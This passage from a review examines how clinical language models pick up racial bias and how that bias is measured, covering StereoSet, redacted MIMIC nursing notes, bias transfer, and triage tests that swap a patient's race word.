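Some of the differences between BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT may therefore be due to chance. Chance is most likely to explain the mortality shifts of 0.003 or 0.004, and least likely to explain the age results, where the curves differ greatly. Training each model with ten random seeds would show whether models with different pretraining differ more than runs of the same model.

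### StereoSet scores for models with and without hospital notes

Studies without task training avoid this problem with seeds, because they test the released models directly. Robinson compared two general models with four scientific or clinical ones using StereoSet, a collection of about 17,000 test sentences on gender, profession, race and religion. The sentences offer a model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. Robinson probably read the scale the wrong way when concluding that most of the medical models were more biased than the general ones, and that hospital notes such as MIMIC-III may contain more stereotyped content than Wikipedia and books.

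Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, define three scores. The language score (lms) shows how often the model prefers a meaningful option to an unrelated one. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of examples in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, so 50 is neutral. A combined score rewards models that do well on both:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

The ideal value is 100 for the combined score and 50 for the stereotype score. Robinson describes a scale on which 0 means high bias and 100 means none, which roughly fits the combined score. But the published figures look like stereotype scores:

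| Model | Trained on MIMIC-III notes | All topics | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | No | 61.97 | 73.33 | 58.21 |
| BERT | No | 57.26 | 63.14 | 53.33 |
| SciBERT | No | 56.22 | 58.04 | 54.68 |
| Public Clinical BERT (all notes) | Yes | 55.46 | 54.51 | 53.95 |
| Public Clinical BERT (discharge summaries) | Yes | 54.80 | 54.12 | 53.33 |
| CORe | Yes | 50.47 | 54.51 | 46.47 |

The arithmetic supports reading these scores as percentages of examples. Every race score corresponds to a whole number of examples out of 962, and every gender score to a whole number out of 255. BERT's race score of 53.33, for instance, is 513 out of 962. A combined score, which multiplies two percentages, normally would not match a whole number of examples.

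The figures support the opposite conclusion when they are read as stereotype scores. RoBERTa has the highest stereotype score, and the models trained on hospital notes are closer to neutral than either general model. For race, there is hardly any difference. Public Clinical BERT selected the stereotype in six more of the 962 examples than BERT did, and each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

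CORe's overall score of 50.47 does not necessarily show a lack of bias. A model that chose at random would also score about 50, and Robinson doesn't give the language scores that would show whether CORe could handle the sentences at all. The comparison also leaves out BioBERT, so it can't isolate what the hospital notes added to public Clinical BERT. These figures don't cover medical stereotypes. At most, they suggest that training on MIMIC-III did not make models noticeably more prone to everyday racial stereotypes.

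### Race words and diseases in BERT and BioBERT

Gray and Wu tested medical associations directly with SD-WEAT, their version of an older method called WEAT. WEAT uses a model's numbers for each word to measure whether one set of words lies closer to a second set than to a third, but it can compare only two groups at a time. SD-WEAT handles several. For race, they pooled 12 words such as "African", "Hispanic" and "Caucasian", drew four at random, split them into two pairs and measured which pair lay closer to which of two sets of diseases. They repeated this 100 times and took the standard deviation of the results as the score. The score is low if the choice of race words makes little difference to the results.

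The diseases, including sickle-cell anaemia and vitiligo, affect racial groups in the United States at different rates. BERT scored 0.637, which was not significant (p = 0.284), and BioBERT scored 0.868 (p < 0.001). Since BioBERT is BERT with more training on biomedical papers, that training probably strengthened the association. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that fill-in-the-blank scores for race changed mainly with training on biomedical papers.

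As with gender, a stronger association is not necessarily harmful, since sickle-cell anaemia is much more common among Black Americans. Gray and Wu leave it to health professionals to decide which associations are desirable. The score doesn't help with that decision because it is a standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary with the race words but not which group the model links to which disease.

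The small disease sets, with only four terms each, are another reason for caution. As a control, the researchers paired the race words with sex-specific conditions such as prostate and ovarian cancer, where they expected no racial pattern. BioBERT showed no significant association, but BERT did, with a score of 0.700 (p < 0.001). LegalBERT, which was trained on laws and court cases, also had a significant score for the race-linked diseases. Some of these results may reflect quirks of rare medical words. The study didn't test models trained on hospital notes, so it provides no direct evidence about models trained on MIMIC-III.

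### How often race and disease occur together in training text

If a model learned its associations only from how often words appear together, a researcher could trace a bias by searching the training text. Chen and colleagues tested this idea with The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They counted how often words for 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups. They then measured how Pythia and Mamba, two families of generative models trained only on The Pile, scored ten versions of statements such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America".

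For each disease, this produced one ranking of the groups from the text and another from the model. For 15 diseases, official US health statistics supplied a third. To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five groups form ten pairs. If two rankings agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, tau is 0.4. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

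In The Pile, White people were mentioned most often near 87 of the 89 diseases. In the official statistics, Indigenous people often had the highest rate. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the official rates, with a tau near zero at every model size. The rankings usually correlated better with the counts from The Pile, but this was clearest for gender. For race, the top group in The Pile was seldom the models' top group. The models also ranked Hispanic people second from the bottom for almost every disease, while in The Pile Indigenous people were in that position for 86 of the 89.

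The final counts for "white" include both the race and phrases such as "white blood cells". The team tried to separate the two, but the software was too slow for such a large collection. A search of MIMIC-III would have the same problem. The models' rankings may also partly reflect how common each group's words are in general, since "black" and "white" could score highly regardless of the disease.

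A mismatch between a model's bias and simple word counts is weak evidence about where the bias came from. Pythia and Mamba had no earlier pretraining that could explain a mismatch, yet their racial rankings still didn't match their training text. A model learns from the whole context of a word, and counting nearby words misses most of that. This weakens Soetan's argument that biases in public Clinical BERT arose within the model. Soetan based that argument on 12 of 15 significant findings for Black patients that ran against the word counts in the notes.

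Chen and colleagues also tested large models trained further on medical literature. Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2, ranked the racial groups noticeably differently from Llama 2 itself, but its rankings were no closer to the real disease rates.

### The same models trained on three collections of text

Maslenkova and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the pretraining text. They trained three designs of generative model (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) from scratch on each of three text collections, producing nine models. HC4 consists mainly of biomedical papers, while SlimPajama and FineWeb are general collections, which the team cut to 89 billion tokens each to match HC4. Models of the same design were therefore trained on the same amount of text with different content.

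The researchers used GPT-4o to adapt exam questions about patients in pain into versions that named an ethnicity and a control version that named none. For each drug, they checked whether naming the ethnicity significantly raised or lowered the probability that the tested model would prescribe it. The score is the number of drugs with a significant increase minus the number with a significant decrease.

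The content of the pretraining text often changed the direction of the effect. For patients described as Black or African American, the models trained on HC4 tended to prescribe more pain medication than for the control, while the general models tended to prescribe less, especially non-opioid drugs. The HC4 models also prescribed more for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients. Model design also affected the results. Unlike the other general models, the Llama model trained on FineWeb was more likely to prescribe opioids for every ethnicity except Asian.

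"More" means more than for a patient with no stated ethnicity, not more than the patient needs. The general models also became less likely to prescribe opioids for white patients, so a lower score for Black patients doesn't by itself show a gap between the two groups. Because the score counts drugs, ten tiny changes affect it more than one large change.

On a separate test of the emotional tone of generated text, the HC4 models were more neutral about ethnicity than the general models, but they had the strongest tendency to prescribe more for particular ethnic groups. A model can therefore do well on a general bias test, as public Clinical BERT did on StereoSet, and still give different answers to a medical question depending on the patient's ethnicity.

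All nine models were tiny by current standards, with 124 to 179 million parameters, and the researchers suspect that some of these sensitivities might diminish in larger models. The models are close to BERT in size, so the results may be more relevant to the older clinical models than to current chatbots. But HC4 contains no hospital notes. Repeating the experiment with MIMIC-III as a fourth collection would show what the notes add, although at about a billion tokens they are too few to train a model from scratch in the same way.

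### Whether bias passes from pretraining to the task

None of these comparisons shows that an association in a pretrained model survives task training. Steed and colleagues tested the idea that it does, which they call the "bias transfer hypothesis", using RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. The second was to recognise toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages, which the team examined for 50 words describing identity, such as "gay" and "Jewish".

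For the biographies, they measured bias before task training with the log-probability method of Kurita and colleagues, comparing "she" and "he" in sentences about each occupation. Afterwards, they compared how often the model correctly identified, say, surgeons whose biographies used "she" and surgeons whose biographies used "he". Between the two measurements, they interfered with the model in several ways:

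- replacing the pretrained model with random numbers, so that it had no pretraining
- adding random noise to its representations of words
- removing or exaggerating the gender direction in those representations
- changing the mix of examples in the task data

Most changes to the pretrained model had little effect on the final bias. A model with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations as the normally pretrained one (correlation 0.93), although its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. Removing the gender direction didn't help either. Surgeons with "he" biographies were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those with "she" biographies.

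The team then estimated how much each stage contributed, using a regression of the form

log(final bias) = b₀ + b₁ × (bias before task training) + b₂ × (share of "she" biographies in the task data) + adjustments for the model and test sentence

A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the final accuracy ratio in favour of "she". Lowering the pretrained model's association of an occupation with "she" by 0.3, a large change, went with an increase of only 0.5%, whereas the ratio would have fallen if the bias had transferred. For toxic comments, false alarms rose by 3.7% with a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's negative associations with an identity word, and by 6.3% with a 10% increase in how often the word appeared in toxic comments.

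This would suggest that the labels are the main source of bias in MIMIC-III, but a model can also rely on what it learned in pretraining when the task data contain no information about a group. When the team deleted every comment containing an identity word from the task data, the pretrained model kept almost the same pattern of bias (correlation 0.93 with the original) and classified a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. A model without pretraining lost the pattern (correlation 0.09).

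MIMIC-III notes mention ethnicity only occasionally, so they fall somewhere between these two cases. Task training might leave the model's earlier associations with a race word largely intact. Or a few mentions might be enough to replace them, since even a small number of comments containing an identity word gave the model without pretraining the same biases as the pretrained one. Counting race words in the task data would be a quick first step towards deciding which is more likely.

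Other experiments disagree about how much carries over from earlier training. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models on labelled tasks with an added penalty for bias, then on new tasks without the penalty, and some of the reduction in bias survived. Unlike removing a gender direction from word representations, this method also changes the model's behaviour on a labelled task. For models that process images and text together, *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that representations converge during task training whichever pretrained model is used, which weakens any transfer.

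The result is very different when users adapt a model by giving it instructions, since this leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four large generative models on sentences with two occupations and a pronoun that could refer to one of them. They measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male, both in ordinary text completion and in answers to an explicit question. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 in every model.

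A high correlation means the pattern of bias stayed the same, though its size may have changed. In the largest Llama 3 model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked the question explicitly. The study used the same measure before and after, which earlier work usually didn't, so some of the weak transfer in older studies could come from comparing two different measures. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim.

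The amount of transfer probably depends on how much task training changes the model, which differs between the MIMIC-III studies. Zhang and colleagues froze baseline clinical BERT, so any association left over from SciBERT's papers could reach the small network unchanged. Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the hospital's labels, and this training could have overwritten earlier associations. A race effect in the frozen system would therefore be stronger evidence that bias came from the pretraining or the notes than the same effect in a fine-tuned model.

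## Race information that stays in notes after race words are removed

Deleting "white" and "black" from a note prevents a swap between the two words from changing a model's prediction, but it doesn't necessarily remove all information about race. The remaining text can still differ between Black and white patients, and a model can learn from those differences. In the main study of this problem, models could usually identify whether a patient was Black or white from nursing notes without race words. A model trained on unequal treatment decisions also repeated part of the inequality.

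### Predicting race from redacted notes

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used 668,768 nursing notes on 28,032 MIMIC-III patients and 3,554,802 notes on 29,807 patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. It included only patients who reported their race as Black or white, and only each patient's first stay. About 10% of the MIMIC-III patients and 20% of the Columbia patients were Black. This study is separate from the same lead author's crisis-line experiment.

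To decide which words to delete, the team trained a simple model to predict race from the original notes, then searched its most predictive words for any that stated race. They found "African-American", "African", "Black" and "Creole" for Black patients, and "Caucasian" and "White" for white patients. They removed these words regardless of capitalization or hyphenation. The Columbia notes still contained identifying details, so the team also removed area codes and the names of places and hospitals, such as "Harlem" and "Brooklyn", from those notes.

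They then trained four models to predict race from the remaining text. Three ignored word order and used the words in all of a patient's notes combined. These were a logistic regression (which adds up a weight for each word), a set of decision trees, and an ensemble of the two. The fourth was SciBERT, fine-tuned on individual notes. The team avoided clinical BERT models because some had already been pretrained on MIMIC-III notes, which could have given them an unfair advantage.

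The ensemble did best, with an AUC of 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 on the Columbia notes (chance would be 0.5).

Age differences don't explain the result. The published counts imply that newborns made up 29% of the Black MIMIC-III patients and 19% of the white ones, so mentions of baby care are a weak clue to race. But the AUC was 0.81 within the newborn unit and between 0.80 and 0.83 in the other MIMIC-III units with published results. It was also 0.80 among patients with diabetes and 0.82 among those with hypertension.

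SciBERT's lower score is poor evidence that BERT-type models are worse at detecting race. SciBERT can't process all of a patient's notes at once, so the team counted a patient as Black if SciBERT labeled any one of their notes Black. The average MIMIC-III patient had 24 notes. If SciBERT mislabeled 5% of a white patient's notes as Black, and the errors were independent, this rule would misclassify about 71% of white patients with 24 notes.

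### Illnesses, skin and family

Deleting more words removed only part of the race information. Removing the common words about skin lowered the ensemble's AUC on MIMIC-III from 0.83 to 0.76. Without the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC was still 0.73, so much of the information must come from weaker clues spread through the rest of the vocabulary.

"Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) were among the strongest clues that a patient was Black in both hospitals, which is medically expected because all three conditions are more common among Black Americans. The strongest clue in MIMIC-III was "mongolian", from "Mongolian spot", an old name for a harmless blue-grey birthmark common in babies with darker skin. Deleting the names of illnesses would remove racial information but make a diagnostic model useless.

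The other skin words are more troubling. "Reddened", "ecchymotic" (bruised), "pale", "bruising" and "rash" were all associated with white patients in MIMIC-III. Adam and colleagues point out that there is no clinical reason for bruising or rashes to be less common in Black patients. Nurses may have overlooked these signs on darker skin, or noticed them and used other words, and the word counts can't show which. Researchers could investigate by comparing how advanced pressure sores were when nurses first recorded them. If nurses were missing early redness in Black patients, the first recorded sores should be more severe in those patients.

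This gap could harm patients even if a model never detected race. If nurses write "reddened" less often about Black patients with the same injury, a model that relies on the word to predict pressure sores will miss more of their cases.

Family words are harder to interpret. Among married women in MIMIC-III, 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients had a note that mentioned a husband, while "family members" appeared in the notes of 14% of white and 22% of Black patients. The difference could come from who visited, who made decisions for the patient or how nurses referred to relatives. Words about religion and origin also indicated race. "Russian" was associated with white patients in both hospitals, and at Columbia "baptist" was associated with Black patients and "kosher" with white ones.

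### Judgements about patients

In MIMIC-III, the word "difficult" was associated with Black patients. Adam and colleagues found it concerning that notes described Black patients as "very difficult" more often. The table gives the share of patients whose notes contained each phrase at least once.

| Phrase | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| "difficult" | 27.9% | 24.9% |
| "very difficult" | 4.94% | 3.87% |
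| "very difficult to" | 3.28% | 2.27% |
| "difficult to understand" | 4.06% | 3.19% |
| "difficult stick" | 2.40% | 1.09% |
| "difficult to arouse" | 1.91% | 1.92% |

The figures support this concern only weakly. "Difficult stick", which has the largest relative difference in the table, means a patient whose veins are hard to reach with a needle. "Very difficult to" usually introduces a task, such as assessing the patient. Subtracting the patients whose notes contain that phrase from all those with "very difficult" in their notes leaves 1.66% of Black patients and 1.60% of white patients, whose notes used "very difficult" only in other ways. Some uses of "very difficult to" could still express a judgement, as in "very difficult to please", but the table doesn't show how many.

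"Demanding" is more clearly a judgement. It appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black and 0.5% of white patients at Columbia. These counts don't adjust for the amount of text, and any given word is more likely to appear in the notes of a patient with a longer stay. But *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a 2024 review, describes a study of other records in which notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing stigmatising language or wording that questioned the patient's account.

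SciBERT had also learned to associate praise with white patients. In one example, it correctly classified an excerpt from a Black patient's note, but its prediction changed to "white" when Adam and colleagues added "Loving and caring, independent with cares" from a white patient's note. They report several such cases but don't say how many they tried.

### Average wording in 1.8 million notes

In *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, Markowitz (2022) looked for differences in wording across a whole hospital, using 1,851,281 notes with about 502 million words. The abstract mentions only "a large US hospital", but the methods section identifies the data as MIMIC-III. The study is therefore a second analysis of the Boston notes and can't show whether the patterns also exist elsewhere.

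Markowitz used a program that calculates what share of the words in a note come from each of several fixed lists. The averages below are adjusted for gender, diagnosis, repeated notes on the same patient and the habits of individual note writers.

| Type of word | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 2.15% | 2.12% | 2.11% |
| Negative emotion | 1.42% | 1.39% | 1.36% |
| Body | 1.87% | 1.79% | 1.97% |
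| Thinking and uncertainty | 4.63% | 4.76% | 4.75% |

The differences in emotion words between white patients and both other groups are statistically significant but tiny. The average note has 271 words, so a difference of 0.03 percentage points in negative emotion words is about one word in every 12 notes. Gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.06% of the variation in each of the six language measures. Markowitz acknowledges that the effects are small and argues that this is typical of everyday bias.

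The difference was larger for the word "pain", which appeared in 22.66% of notes about white patients, 19.77% about Black patients and 14.73% about Asian patients. Markowitz concludes that physicians focused less on the pain of Black and Asian patients. This would fit the evidence that Black patients receive less pain relief, but there are other explanations. The percentages lack the adjustments used in the table. Notes about newborns probably mention pain less often than notes about adults, and newborns made up a larger share of Black patients than of white patients in Adam and colleagues' MIMIC-III sample. A word count also treats "no pain" and "severe pain" alike.

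The paper's examples show how easily such counts can mislead. Markowitz quotes an infant's care plan to illustrate less attention to a Black man's pain. The comparison note, about a white "man", records discomfort after a circumcision and is probably also about a baby. The list of thinking words includes "lead", which means an electrode in one quoted heart tracing and accounts for three of the eight words counted there. Markowitz writes about physicians throughout, but nurses and other staff wrote many of the notes.

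Markowitz also interprets both more and fewer emotion words as signs of bias. Notes about women contain more emotion words than notes about men, which Markowitz attributes to a stereotype of women as emotional. Notes about Black patients contain fewer than notes about white patients, which Markowitz attributes to neglect of their feelings. Both explanations are possible, but word counts alone can't confirm either.

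These averages can be tiny even though the AUC is 0.83. An average over hundreds of words can hide a large difference in one of them, such as "reddened", and a model can combine many clues that would each be useless alone.

### Race stated and race implied

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that only 4.3% of the MIMIC-III discharge summaries in their sample of Black and white adults mentioned race, so deleting race words would leave nearly all of these summaries unchanged.

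The best guide to what else the notes reveal is Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues (2024), in *C-REACT*, a public collection of 17,281 labelled sentences from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Four people without clinical training marked every phrase that fell into one of four categories:

- race, as in "Pt is 42 yo AA female", where "AA" means African American
- ethnicity, as in "Pt is 23 yo Latino"
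- country of origin, as in "Pt is a 23 yo Korean female"
- language, as in "Pt required a Spanish interpreter"

About 4,800 sentences contained at least one such phrase. The team deliberately favoured sentences with race-related keywords, so this count is not an estimate of how common such phrases are.

Ten clinicians separately decided which race and ethnicity, if any, each sentence indicated. Their agreement was moderate to almost perfect for the Black, Asian, white and Latino categories. They also assigned a race or ethnicity to some sentences without any marked phrase, including ones about food, occupation or war. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues don't consider these topics evidence of race, but kept the clinicians' answers so that other researchers could decide for themselves. The labels depend on what the note's author wrote, which may not match how the patient identifies.

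The first example shows that Adam and colleagues' list of deleted words omits "AA". The omission probably had little effect, because they built the list from the words that best predicted race, and "AA" isn't among the ten strongest remaining clues for Black patients at either hospital. Still, a hospital using the same list would leave some direct statements of race in its notes. It would also delete medical information, such as "black" in "black stools", a possible sign of bleeding.

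A longer list of removed words could include countries and languages, but it couldn't cover every association a model has learned. Ahsan and Wallace examined Gemma 2, a general-purpose generative model from Google, with a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The single feature that best predicted whether a summary was about a Black patient had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller version of the model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common in Black patients, but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

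The researchers used the MIMIC-III summaries to find the feature, not to train Gemma 2, so the association between Black identity and incarceration was already in the model. The same may be true of SciBERT, which completed "sent to" with "prison". A note that mentions a gunshot wound could activate the feature without containing a race word.

Vital signs can carry racial information. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation in intensive-care patients from many US hospitals. They matched 844 Black and 844 white patients on age, gender, diagnosis and severity, and reached an AUC of 0.74. Much of the information came from the fingertip oxygen sensor, because skin colour affects its readings. Models using these readings with heart and breathing rates reached 0.72, compared with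 0.60 when oxygen levels came from a line in an artery. Nurses often copy such readings into their notes, and removing race words leaves them there.

### What physicians could detect

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to judge race from ten redacted MIMIC-III notes, five about Black patients and five about white patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They identified 70% of the white patients but only 37% of the Black ones, probably because they tended to assume a patient was white. They described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Those who reported having "some idea" were right 40% of the time, which was worse than average.

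The researchers conclude that models can detect race in these notes and human experts can't, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. They chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50% on this set. The physicians also had only one note for each patient, while the ensemble used all of a patient's notes. A fair test would give both the same random sample.

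Physicians rarely recognised a patient's race from notes with the race words removed. So if a model used "reddened" or "family members" as a substitute for race, a clinician checking what influenced its prediction might see only ordinary nursing language.

### A simulated treatment

A model that can detect race won't necessarily use it. To test whether one would, Adam and colleagues combined real notes with an invented treatment, so that they knew exactly how unfair the training data were:

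1. Take all 2,014 Black adults in the MIMIC-III sample and 2,014 randomly chosen white adults.
2. Give a random half of each group a condition that makes them eligible for treatment, such as acute pain.
3. Treat eligible white patients more often than eligible Black patients. For a 10-point disparity, treat 80% of the white patients and 70% of the Black patients.
4. Train a logistic regression on 80% of all the patients to predict who received treatment, using the race-redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition.
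5. Compare the model's recommendations for Black and white patients among the remaining 20%.
6. Repeat the simulation 100 times for each size of disparity, from 10 to 50 points.

At a 10-point disparity, about 1,007 patients in each group are eligible for treatment, and about 806 white and 705 Black patients receive it. The groups are constructed to need treatment equally often, so a fair model would recommend it equally often for both.

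When the training data had a 10-point treatment disparity, the model was about 3 points less likely to recommend treatment for Black patients. With a 30-point disparity, the gap was nearly 10 points. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gaps were smaller than the original disparities because the model couldn't detect race perfectly.

The size of the gap also depends on how the model turns a probability into a recommendation, which the paper doesn't explain, so the result doesn't show that models generally reproduce a third of a disparity. If a model estimated the 80% and 70% treatment rates perfectly and recommended treatment whenever the probability was above 50%, it would recommend treatment for every eligible patient and there would be no gap. With a cutoff of 75%, it would recommend treatment for every eligible white patient and no eligible Black patient. It is also unclear whether the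 published gaps cover all patients or only eligible ones. Only half the patients were eligible, so a 10-point disparity among them is 5 points across all patients. If the published gaps cover all patients, a 3-point gap would be more than half of the original disparity.

Because the team assigned the condition at random, the notes contained no medical reason for the treatment, and race was the only useful information the model could extract from them. Real notes contain medical reasons, which might make a model rely less on clues to race. But those reasons can be recorded unequally, as with missing pain scores. The model was a logistic regression, and nobody appears to have repeated the simulation with a BERT-type model. Training a second version on the original notes would have shown how much deleting the race words helped.

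In this experiment, the bias came entirely from the labels, since the logistic regression had no pretraining. An edited-note test wouldn't detect this bias, because a system that deletes race words gives the same answer whichever race word the tester inserts.

Race information left in notes may affect some tasks less. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) examined a model that identifies where a cancer started from pathology reports. The features it used barely overlapped with those that predicted race, and removing the overlapping features changed its accuracy for white, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points. Pathology reports mostly describe tissue, and the cancer site label is less likely than a decision about pain relief to depend on how staff treated the patient.

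### The argument over removing race

There is a related debate in medicine about formulas that explicitly include race. A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from such tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review by the US health policy organisation KFF. The best-known example is the equation for estimating kidney function, which dropped race in a 2021 version. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted this version unevenly. After a group of Philadelphia-area health systems adopted a race-free equation, 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list, according to *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, by the nursing leadership organisation AONL.

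Opponents of removing race from clinical tools argue that doing so could make the tools less precise and so worsen care. DiMe, a digital medicine society, answers that evidence-based factors specific to the patient are better than broad racial categories. In a formula, the race adjustment is a visible term with a known effect. A model trained on notes may have no such term, and its developers can't assume that deleting race words has removed all racial information from it.

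A hospital can remove race from a model's inputs but keep it in its database. The hospital needs that record to measure whether the model misses more cases among Black patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) compared models trained with and without race on MIMIC-IV data. It found that including race might lead models to underestimate some groups' probability of admission, and suggested that race may be better suited to checking a model's fairness than to making predictions.

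*Natural language processing for electronic health records in anaesthesiology* (2024) describes making a model blind to race as an unsolved problem when other features of the notes correlate with race. The paper suggests monitoring care directly. If doctors test Black patients for diabetes too rarely, for example, a hospital could compare testing rates by race and test a small random sample of patients. Unlike deleting words from the notes, the random tests would also provide labels that don't depend on which patients doctors chose to test.

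## Changing the race word in treatment and triage questions

BERT-type clinical models mostly predict diagnoses and deaths, so tests on them show little about how a race word affects treatment. When SciBERT chose between hospital and prison, it was only completing a sentence. Generative models write answers instead of filling in blanks, so researchers can test treatment directly by changing the race word in a note and asking which drug to prescribe or how soon a doctor should see the patient.

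Unlike baseline clinical BERT, generative models are first trained to predict the next word in huge general text collections, then usually trained further using ratings of their answers. Several studies take their test patients from MIMIC databases but use the models as released, without further pretraining on MIMIC-III notes. Their results can show whether the effect of a race word recurs in other models, but not what BERT learned from the notes.

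The effect recurs, but its direction often differs from what disparities in real care would suggest. In most recent tests on emergency cases, models rated a patient as more urgent when the description said "Black" than when it said "white".

### Early tests of GPT models

Q-Pain, a 2021 set of questions about pain medication, was an early example of this kind of test and was used on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Zack and colleagues (2024) examined racial and gender bias in GPT-4. When they asked it to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it wrote about a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time, according to *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026). This shows a strong association between race and an illness, but not whether GPT-4 would treat a Black patient with sarcoidosis differently from a white one.

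Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, looked more directly at treatment. They took 200 recent case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and used GPT models to remove any mention of race and add one of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote ten full reports for each version, each including a treatment plan, the expected cost without insurance and the expected number of days in hospital.

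GPT-3.5 predicted a higher cost for the white version than for the Black version in 59% of comparisons, and a longer stay in 58.5%. The paper's figure of "18.00% more" for white patients is the difference between 59% and 41%, the shares of comparisons in which the white and Black versions had the higher predicted cost. It doesn't mean that the predicted costs were 18% higher.

The statistical tests also overstate the evidence because they use 4,000 reports for each pair of groups, and ten reports about one patient are not ten independent observations. If each of the 200 patients counts only once, a split of 59% to 41% has a p-value of about 0.01, which still suggests a preference but with much less certainty. A language model inserted the race word and may have changed other words at the same time.

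GPT-4's cost predictions were more balanced, although it still tended to predict longer stays for white patients. It also gave indefinite answers more often, with no definite cost in 29% of its reports and no definite length of stay in 38%.

To test survival predictions, Yang and colleagues used a second set of patients, all of whom had died after treatment, and removed the ending from each report. GPT-3.5 predicted death for 61.3% of the Black versions and 56.9% of the white versions. Since all the patients had died, the predictions for the Black versions were more accurate, and the researchers interpret the gap as undue optimism about white patients. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the gap could also be due to chance.

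Three members of the team read some of the reports and found that GPT-3.5 gave white patients clearly better treatment in 11 of the 200 cases. In one example, it recommended surgery for white patients with cancer and conservative care in an intensive-care unit for Black patients. Such differences in treatment would matter more than differences in predicted bills. But the reports varied at random, so another group probably received the better plan in some cases. Without a count of those cases, the 11 mean little.

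### Emergency cases with many patient backgrounds

In April 2025, Omar and colleagues published the largest test so far, in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). That is about six recommendations from each model for each version of a case.

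The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarises these results, reports that the patterns were consistent across all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests.

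That summary combines three groups of patients and three kinds of recommendation, so it doesn't show which change affected Black patients most. It gives an effect size for LGBTQIA+ patients (six to seven times as many recommendations for a mental health assessment) but none for race. With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than the p-value.

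### Triage by race and sex

Lee and colleagues published average triage levels for each group, which makes the size of the effect easier to see. Many American emergency departments triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which rates how soon a patient needs care from 1 (needs immediate, life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers started with 205 patients in the public sample of MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency records of the same Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-III. They dropped patients with mostly missing data, which left 190, and made 12 versions of each case by combining two sexes with six racial groups, for a total of 2,280 versions.

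Seven models rated every version. The table gives the average difference in triage level between the Black and white versions, calculated from the published averages. Positive numbers mean the models rated the Black version as more urgent. The significance test covers all six racial groups together, not only these two.

| Model | Men | Women | Significant race effect | Patients the averages fit |
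|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.04 | 0.03 | Yes | 190 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.06 | 0.01 | No | 190 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.17 | Yes | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.09 | Yes | 44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.40 | Yes | 60 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.48 | Yes | 42 |
| o3-mini | −0.02 | 0.01 | No | 190 |

All five models with a significant race effect rated the Black version as more urgent for both sexes. The gap was larger for men in GPT-4o mini and for women in both Claude models. The most favoured group was often Native Hawaiian women, whom GPT-4o mini rated at 2.38 on average, compared with 3.05 for white men.

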